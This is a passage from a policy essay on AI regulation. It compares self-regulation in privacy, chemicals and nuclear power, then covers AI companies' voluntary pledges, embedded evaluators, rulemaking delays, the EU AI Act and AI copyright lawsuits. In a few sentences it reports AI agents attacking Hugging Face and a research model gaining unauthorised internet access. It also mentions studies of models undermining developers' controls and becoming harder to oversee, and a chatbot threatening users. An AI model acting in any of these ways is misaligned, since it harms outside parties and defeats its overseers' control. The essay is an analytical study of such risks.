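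In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) use this history to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. That is partly true, since biologists warned of the risks and wrote most of the rules, but a government agency enforced them. The historian Susan Wright argues that scientists and companies who wanted fewer controls strongly influenced the NIH, and she questions the usual account that it simply followed the evidence. By 1980 firms were hoping to sell drugs made with the new methods, and the Supreme Court had ruled that they could patent living organisms. Later experience suggests that relaxing the rules was reasonable, but the case is a weak test of whether an agency can tighten a rule when an industry objects. An easy amendment procedure, like a sunset clause, can remove a rule that people still need.

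British scientists chose a method closer to deciding narrowly. Fredrickson contrasted the Americans' long written code with Britain's minimum rules, which a central committee developed case by case, like common law. Britain also relaxed its controls within a few years. The two cases therefore give little reason to think that the breadth of the first decision determined how well either country learned. Both had a central body that saw proposed experiments beforehand and could change its requirements.

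The NIH's approach would be harder to copy for AI because private companies build the most advanced systems and do not depend on government research grants. The NIH guidelines never bound privately funded laboratories, although most companies chose to follow them. In 1980 a senator proposed requiring such companies to at least tell the government what they were doing, but Congress took no action. An AI regulator would need a statute to compel firms to comply. To keep the NIH's flexibility, that statute would have to set the broad duty and let the regulator change the technical details with about a month's notice, which ordinary American rulemaking seldom allows.

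## What voluntary self-regulation has achieved

If a regulator penalises one developer for its agent's break-in but leaves the general question open, other developers still have to decide how closely to watch their own agents. They will do so through company policies, industry codes and promises to governments. This is self-regulation, in which firms set their own standards and enforce them, if at all, among themselves. Researchers have measured how well it worked in a few industries.

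### Privacy on the early web

In the late 1990s the FTC let most websites regulate their own use of personal data and checked the results against four principles. A site should tell visitors what it collects (notice), let them refuse some uses (choice), let them see their own data (access) and protect the data from theft (security).

| Year | Sites surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 674 commercial sites | 14% gave any notice |
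| 1999 | 361 busy commercial sites | 10% touched on all four principles |
| 2000 | 335 busy sites chosen at random | 20% followed all four, at least in part |
| 2000 | 91 of the 100 busiest sites | 42% followed all four, at least in part |

The 1998 sample was one of six, which together covered over 1,400 sites. The FTC concluded that voluntary efforts had "fallen short of what is needed to protect consumers". It asked Congress for a law to protect children's data, and Congress passed one four months after the report, as the FTC told legislators in 1999. The law did not cover adults' data. Many more sites posted privacy statements in 1999, and a majority of the commissioners recommended giving the industry more time, according to FTC testimony from 2000.

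By 2000, 97 percent of the randomly chosen sites collected personal data, and 62 percent of those had a privacy policy, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*. That was a large improvement on the earlier sample's 14 percent, even allowing for the busier sites in the later one. But a lawyer can write a privacy policy in about an afternoon, and far fewer sites had taken on harder duties, such as letting people see their own records.

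In May 2000 the commissioners voted three to two to issue the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), which asked Congress to make all four principles law. Commissioner Orson Swindle complained in a dissent printed with the report that no numbers could ever be high enough to satisfy the majority. He pointed to reports that companies were abandoning services for children to avoid the new rules. Senators showed interest at a hearing that month but did not consider a specific bill, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation*. A new FTC chairman dropped the request in 2001, and Congress still had not passed a general privacy law when California adopted its own in 2018.

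The industry's privacy promises gave the FTC something to enforce. A company that breaks its published privacy policy deceives its customers, so the agency could act case by case under its existing power over deceptive practices. This suits a regulator that decides narrowly, but it also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

### Chemical makers without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry's trade association, worried about public hostility, started a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the programme's first decade, the association did not punish members that ignored the codes.

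King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, led firms to pollute less. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, gave more weight to more harmful chemicals, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit penalties.

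A later review, Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), discusses several reasons why such programmes struggle. The firms with the worst records may be the most eager to join, because they have the most to gain from a good reputation. Once they have joined, they can make less effort, since outsiders can't easily tell which members are diligent. Firms that stay out also benefit if the industry's reputation recovers.

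The study does not prove that joining made companies pollute more, because members and non-members may have differed in ways the data did not capture. It also measured only pollution, although the codes covered accidents too. But it is better evidence than most, because it had a comparison group and did not rely on what the companies chose to publish.

The association eventually changed Responsible Care. In 2002 its spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. That research would not have been possible without the compulsory emissions reports.

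### Nuclear operators and their shared risk

The strongest case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, closely inspect and grade each plant. INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, which did not intend it to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991).

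Utilities obey INPO partly because they fear each other's accidents. Another meltdown anywhere in the country could have turned the public against every reactor, which is why Joseph Rees called his study of the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same reason why the industry was willing to give INPO so much power over its members.

Poor INPO ratings also have consequences. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a poor rating affects what a plant pays for insurance. If managers do not respond, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. INPO took time to establish these powers. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it.

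INPO's influence also depended on the regulator. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the owner's management so severely that its top executives left. A letter from INPO has more influence when the plant is already closed and only the NRC can let it reopen.

Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear and financial regulation, give INPO part of the credit for the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk. Nobody can say how much it deserves, because every American nuclear operator belonged, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Much of the favourable testimony also comes from people close to INPO, such as its former head James Ellis. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which probably makes staff more candid but prevents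 outsiders from checking its judgement.

Like the utilities, the developers of the most capable AI systems are few and share a reputation. But most utilities had a local monopoly when they founded INPO, so they did not lose customers to a rival when they shut down a plant for repairs, as an AI developer might if it delayed a model. Even nuclear power may be losing the conditions that made INPO work, since E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that some reactor start-ups are reluctant to join.

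After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

### What AI companies promised and published

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the next year. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model.

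*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped sales. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps market the models. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government, through testing agreements. Some high scores are also weak evidence that companies kept their promises. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was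 92 percent, partly because half of the companies made no models that produce either.

The White House set up no way to monitor the pledges and no penalty for breaking them, so outsiders had to infer compliance from blog posts and technical reports. A score of zero may mean only that a company published nothing on the subject, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. A high score does not prove that the pledges worked, because the companies might have done the same things anyway.

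At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies also agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will find and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that existed at the time. Six of the companies that had agreed to publish one had not done so. The paper used 65 criteria, drawn mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

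Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a young industry with aviation is harsh. A more informative benchmark is an imaginary company that copied the best existing answer to every question, which would score 54 percent. At least one competitor had already written down each of those commitments, so most firms could have promised far more without inventing anything. The largest gap was in governance, where a company can borrow ideas from banks, such as a board risk committee.

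A company's conduct can also differ from its written promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and reports such results. Other firms may be more careful than their frameworks suggest. Without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell whether a firm does more or less than its framework says.

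### Outside assessors and pauses in 2026

In 2026 two companies went well beyond published policies. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the news alarmed the public. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators.

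In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun work with access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of confidential information but cannot veto a report. This is a real change, because no company in the study by Stelling and colleagues had committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference.

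OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are narrower. The company admitted four organisations, each to study particular questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot covering OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

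Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

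Other safety researchers agreed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It is right about the standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point and adds that there is no settled way to pay for such work. An assessor that depends on the company for access, and perhaps for income, has a reason to soften its criticism.

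OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

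These decisions are better evidence of restraint than any framework, because they delayed products while competitors kept working. But OpenAI made them during weeks of bad publicity, when further trouble might have led to legislation, so it is hard to know what it would have done without that scrutiny. The company decided what counted as safe enough and how long to pause. Another developer with the same test results could have released the model.

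### Speed, expertise and flexibility

Many supporters of voluntary self-regulation call it soft law, meaning codes, guidance and standards that courts do not enforce directly. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in 2022 that soft law is quicker than legislation, uses technical expertise, and is easier to revise when the technology changes.

Speed is a strong argument for soft law. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors about nine weeks after Altman's pledge, while the FDA took five years to extend its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes. But soft law is quick only for firms that want to take part. The six companies that published no framework after the Seoul summit faced no enforceable deadline.

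Thierer is also right that developers know things regulators do not. The terms on which METR and Apollo work are experiments in how much access an assessor needs. A regulator could learn from both, but will learn much less if companies do not share the results.

Firms can revise voluntary standards when they learn that one was badly designed, but they can also weaken one that has become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two developers' frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If every developer did this, each could cite the others to justify lowering its own standards.

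Anthropic's policy once committed the company to pausing under certain conditions, regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026 but published its reasons at length, so critics could dispute them. xAI gave its readers no such explanation. An agency that weakens a binding rule usually has to explain its decision too, and also has to defend that explanation in court.

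### Whether it displaces law or prepares it

The web privacy surveys are the best evidence here that self-regulation can displace law. In 1999 the FTC treated partial progress as a reason to wait, and when it changed its mind, it had little time left to persuade Congress. This resembles the entrenchment that Wansley described, although the change of chairman may have mattered more than any growth in the industry's power. Congress could also act when it wanted to, as it did when it passed the children's privacy law.

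It is hard to tell whether voluntary codes affect later legislation, because industries do not adopt codes at random. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public and government distrust, and those industries are the most likely to face new laws anyway. If a law follows a code, the same distrust may have produced both. If no law follows, the code may have prevented it, or the distrust may have faded.

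So far, voluntary measures in AI have done more to prepare for regulation than to displace it. The White House pledges were meant to last only until regulations covered the same issues. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and companies can comply with part of the EU's AI Act by signing a code that calls for such frameworks. METR's voluntary access has also given lawmakers information they can use. In November 2026, its report on how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR.

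A law prepared in this way can inherit the faults of the standards it adopts. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It will be difficult to fine a company for not pausing if it has written only that it "may consider" a pause. This gives companies an incentive to promise little, as websites had in 2000. To avoid this problem, a legislature has to set the minimum requirements itself.

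The claim that self-regulation generally displaces law is therefore too strong. Self-regulation seems most likely to delay a law when officials accept early progress on the easy parts as a reason to wait. It seems most useful when someone outside the industry can measure the results and act on them. The FTC could measure results but had to ask Congress for a general law, whereas the NRC could close a plant. METR and Apollo can publish a warning about a model, but they cannot stop a company from training it.

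## How fast AI changes and how long decisions take

Waiting has option value only if officials learn something in time to use it. In the two-period example, everyone learned the truth after one period and the regulator could act at once. Real agencies often need years to turn what they know into a binding rule, and AI keeps changing while they work.

### How long American rules take

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, examined a random sample of 16 important rules from four agencies. The rules took about four years on average from the start of work to the final text, with a range of about one year to nearly 14. Sixteen rules cannot represent the whole government, but the agencies had little data of their own on how long rules took.

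Workplace safety standards took longer still. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that those developed between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. Experts and officials blamed the delays on extra procedures, strict judicial review and shifting priorities, since work on one standard drew attention away from others.

Dickinson's complaint that American rulemaking has ossified goes back to the early 1990s. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that procedures, required analyses and outside reviews had made rulemaking so laborious that its advantage over deciding case by case had become less clear. If this is right, it favours narrow decisions, which spare an agency most of this work.

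Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked the claim against 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife, issued between 1950 and 1990. Rulemaking slowed after 1975. The share of rules the department finished within a year of proposing them fell from about 90 percent to about 65 percent. But it still finished about 90 percent within two years, and fewer than 1 percent took five years. It also issued over 50 percent more rules a year than before, and the Yackees found no sign that it had turned to press releases or individual decisions instead of rules. Some of the extra time went into explaining the rules. The National Park Service's average final rule grew from about 850 words to about 4,000, partly because the agency now had to answer public comments.

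Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, admired the study but rejected its conclusion. The Yackees had measured only the time after an agency published its proposal, and much of the work comes earlier. In a study of 90 rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Wagner, Barnes and Peters found that the agency spent an average of four years preparing each proposal and another year and a half finishing the rule. Pierce also admitted that he and others had described ossification too broadly. Most rules are uncontroversial and go through quickly, so he limited the claim to the hundred or so each year with large economic stakes.

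Pierce went too far when he applied the EPA's ratio to the Interior Department, which would mean that most of the department's rules took six to eight years. A limit on signs in a Washington park needs much less preparation than a standard for toxic emissions. But his estimate would probably hold for a general rule on advanced AI, because such a rule would have high stakes and determined opponents.

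He also regretted that nobody had measured how long a large number of such rules took. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stronger regulation, later did this using more than 20 years of official agendas. Its report *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, but 3.4 years for those finished in 2015 and 3.8 for those finished in 2016. A legislature cannot easily speed this up by setting a deadline. Pierce observed in a piece for the GW Regulatory Studies Center that agencies rarely meet statutory deadlines.

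Agencies move faster when they can skip steps. According to GAO, federal agencies issued 55 rules on COVID-19 by expedited routes during the pandemic and claimed good cause for 41 of them. State agencies also seem to be slowed less by procedure than the theory predicts, which matters because California and other states have begun to regulate AI. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and concluded that their agencies issue many rules. Leaders do, however, have some reason to describe their agencies as productive.

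Deciding a single case is not always quicker than making a rule. Madison River settled within a month, and California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the crash. But the FCC took six years to fine the mobile carriers, and lawsuits over AI can also last for years. An agency loses much of the speed that makes narrow decisions attractive if it cannot suspend a permit and must instead investigate a firm, prove a violation and defend a penalty.

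### Seven years for the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI by the risk of each use, with heavy duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). The act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages.

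In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. The change became law eight months later, in July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The last of these duties will apply more than seven years after the Commission proposed the act.

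The slow start helped in one way, because an act finished in early 2022 might well have had no rules for general-purpose models. Few politicians were thinking about those models until ChatGPT appeared that November. The later delay is harder to defend as time for learning about AI. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the delay's purpose was to prepare the necessary standards and support measures. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing this.

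### How fast AI changes

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of the same name, made up of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best model at the time scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent. That model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools probably explain only part of such a large rise.

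The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al.) reported a best score of 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same announcement reported a score of about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a regulator that had studied only one developer's agent could have badly misjudged another's.

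| Change or decision | Time |
|---|---|
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index rises from 2.5% to 41.3% | 13 months |
| Best score on Humanity's Last Exam rises from 8% to 74.2% | 22 months |
| Average economically significant US rule (Public Citizen) | 2.4 years |
| Average of 16 important US rules (GAO) | About 4 years |
| Average of 90 EPA rules, including preparation | About 5.5 years |
| Average US workplace safety standard (GAO) | More than 7 years |
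| EU AI Act, from proposal to the last high-risk duties | More than 7 years |

If an agency had begun a four-year rulemaking in January 2025 that depended on what AI could then do, it would finish in January 2029, and its earliest evidence would describe systems that nobody still used. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, after which scores no longer distinguish them. They warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI gains transformative abilities in the late 2020s. Speed matters less for a rule that does not depend on current abilities, such as a duty to report break-ins, which is as useful for an agent that completes 41 percent of its projects as for one that completes 2.5 percent.

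Expert forecasts have also changed quickly. Between two surveys held a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that asking the same question in a different way can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so the change may not reflect rapid learning.

### What the scores leave out

Both tests measure what a model can do when asked. A high score on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that a model could help a chemist, and perhaps a poisoner, but it does not show whether the model would refuse the poisoner or whether the poisoner could carry out its instructions. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence about jobs because it uses work that people were paid to do. Even so, an agent that fails on most projects may save a customer little if somebody has to check everything it produces. Neither score helps predict whether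 an agent that gets stuck on a task will break into another company's network.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study by Ren and colleagues, who found that many tests designed to measure safety mostly reflected a model's general ability. A developer could therefore report better safety scores simply because its new model was more capable. Some harms are also easier to test for than others. For example, developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but models trained this way still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect.

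A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. An AI model's record is even weaker evidence that its successor is safe, because the successor can do things the old model could not.

More ability does not always mean more harm, either. An agent that is good at finding security flaws helps both the people who fix them and those who exploit them. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise officials to ask whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. Officials can't determine this from exam scores, because the balance also depends on how quickly hospitals and banks repair their software.

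### The dispute over evidence

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an evidence dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma is worst if officials can't affect how fast evidence arrives. Casper and colleagues argue that they can, because AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company dealt with the problem but never published a report on its cause.

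Casper and colleagues also warn that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 several members of Congress objected to SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, saying there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The comparison is weaker than Casper and colleagues suggest. By 1965 researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer, so the doctor was dismissing existing evidence, whereas nobody in 2024 had seen an AI model cause mass casualties. Asking for evidence can also protect people from false alarms, such as the fear that mobile phones cause cancer.

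The effect of demanding scientific proof depends on who has to supply it. If an agency has to prove harm before it can make a rule, missing evidence helps the industry. Vape makers had to supply the proof to the FDA, so gaps in the evidence counted against them. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, therefore went too far when he called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

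Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully enacted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

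Casper and colleagues regard the cost of the simplest measures, such as registration, as practically negligible. That seems right for a form that a few large developers have to fill in, but less so for an outside risk assessment of every advanced model. Getting companies to be candid is a harder problem. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice telling companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may find the document. A company required to write a risk report will still want its lawyers to make it as bland as possible. Letting courts compare the report with competitors' reports, as they suggest, might help, though it would also make honesty riskier for the first company to admit a problem.

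Officials also need enough staff to read what they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI policy, discusses the danger of information capture, in which regulated firms gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

Casper and colleagues were particularly critical of a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Five of its authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the two sides disagreed less than the criticism implies. The article asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and it called for incident reporting and a register of models, though without giving regulators a particular role.

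The gap then narrowed further. Several of the same people helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared for Newsom after the veto. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that the state collect reports of harmful incidents. In *Science* that year, Bommasani and others argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. The duties recommended in the report apply broadly but demand little, and a regulator could adopt them early and still decide narrowly about what AI systems may do.

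### What waiting has answered

In December 2024 the investor Martin Casado could still write that talk of AI's added risks mostly concerned research questions and hypotheticals. Two years later, officials who had waited knew much more about what AI could do. Models could answer most questions on an exam written to be too hard for them, and agents could complete a large share of paid freelance projects. The attack on Hugging Face had shown that agents could harm a company outside a test.

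We can't tell from one attack how often agents will do such things or how much damage the next one will cause. Two years is also too short a time to learn how growing up with chatbots affects children. People still disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, and several years without one would do little to settle the question if each year's systems differ greatly from the last.

Some questions do not depend on this kind of evidence. Whether a developer should pay for all the harm its agent causes, or only for harm caused by the developer's own carelessness, is partly a choice about fairness, and officials could have started on it in 2023 as easily as in 2026. Waiting may even worsen the evidence about how models behave when nobody is watching, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

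## What lawsuits over AI have decided so far

Lawsuits have forced American judges to take up some of these choices. Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, argued that courts were already regulating AI by deciding private lawsuits. She studied 14 suits filed by October 2023 over generative AI, which creates new text or images. She hoped such suits would put problems on the public agenda and make secretive companies disclose information. But she worried that the first cases would be unrepresentative, as Schauer had warned about cases in general, and that a few courts would hear most of them. Judges and companies might then apply the early rulings to situations they did not fit.

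Six lawsuits now offer a partial test of these expectations.

| Case | Main question | Breadth of the main ruling | Time from filing to that ruling | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | May a firm train a search tool on a rival's legal summaries? | Narrow result, with reasoning that may reach further | 6 years 4 months, including appeal | Ross lost the appeal; other claims remain |
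| Bartz v. Anthropic | May a developer train on books, and keep pirated copies? | Fairly wide on training, narrow on piracy | 10 months | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | May a developer train on books without permission? | Very narrow result, wide remarks | Almost 2 years | Meta won on training |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | May a developer train on news articles? | No ruling on this yet | Nearly 3 years so far | Awaiting a decision |
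| Walters v. OpenAI | Is a developer liable for a chatbot's false accusation? | Closely tied to the facts | Almost 2 years | OpenAI won in the trial court |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Can a parent sue a chatbot's maker over a child's suicide? | Narrow and preliminary | 7 months | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |

The four copyright cases depend largely on fair use, which lets people copy some protected work without permission. Judges consider why the defendant copied, what kind of work it was, how much the defendant took and how the copying affects the market for the work. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. When Congress put fair use into the Copyright Act of 1976, it expected courts to keep adapting the doctrine case by case. AI training is therefore a good test of that method, because judges were already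 using it.

### A first appeal about legal summaries

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' plain-English questions with relevant passages from court opinions. To help train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos and based many of the memos' questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. Ross shut down its platform the next year because of the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

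In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, decided that a jury should consider fair use. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* recounts that he postponed the trial two days before it was due to start and, in February 2025, reversed himself on nearly every issue. He ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026, the first decision by an American appeals court on whether AI training is fair use.

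Solow-Niederman had warned that this case might mislead later courts, and it is unusual. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that Ross's system was not generative, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed directly with the company it copied. Ross had also been out of business for five years, so the judges could rule against it without taking a product away from anyone.

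The appeals court tried to limit what it was deciding. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges could have avoided ruling on fair use if they had found that copyright did not protect the headnotes, but they found that it did, so they had to decide whether Ross's copying was fair.

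Their reasoning is harder to limit to the cases at hand. Ross argued that training was a new purpose because its users never saw a headnote. The court looked at what the training was for and concluded that Ross and Westlaw both used headnotes to help people find law. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) suggests that courts will apply this method more widely than the result. If a judge applied it to a chatbot, the answer might depend on the chatbot's task. Answering questions about today's news is fairly close to a newspaper's purpose, while writing software is not.

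Almost immediately, others began to interpret the decision too broadly. Nine days after it, Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Later that month, Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, presented the ruling as one against AI training wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. That would cover far more than a start-up copying a direct rival.

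Judges have been more careful so far. Sag (2025) observed at the time, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, that Bibas's 2025 decision also drew attention for what it might mean for generative AI. Yet four months later, two judges in California ruled in favour of AI developers on training.

### Two judges who disagreed

The same federal district court issued the two California rulings two days apart in June 2025. In Bartz, three writers had sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use because it was highly transformative. He compared the writers' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. But he held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library.

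In Kadrey, 13 writers sued Meta over its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the schoolchildren comparison because one company can use a model to produce far more competing works than any class of children could. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in most cases, since large numbers of AI-written books could reduce the market for human ones. He still ruled for Meta because the writers had offered little evidence of such harm (Contreras, 2026). The ruling bound only those 13 writers, and Chhabria said it did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

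The decision was about as narrow as one on this subject could be, but lawyers are now arguing in New York over Chhabria's remarks about market harm, which had no effect on who won. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that several of the briefs supporting OpenAI attack the theory in those remarks, known as market dilution.

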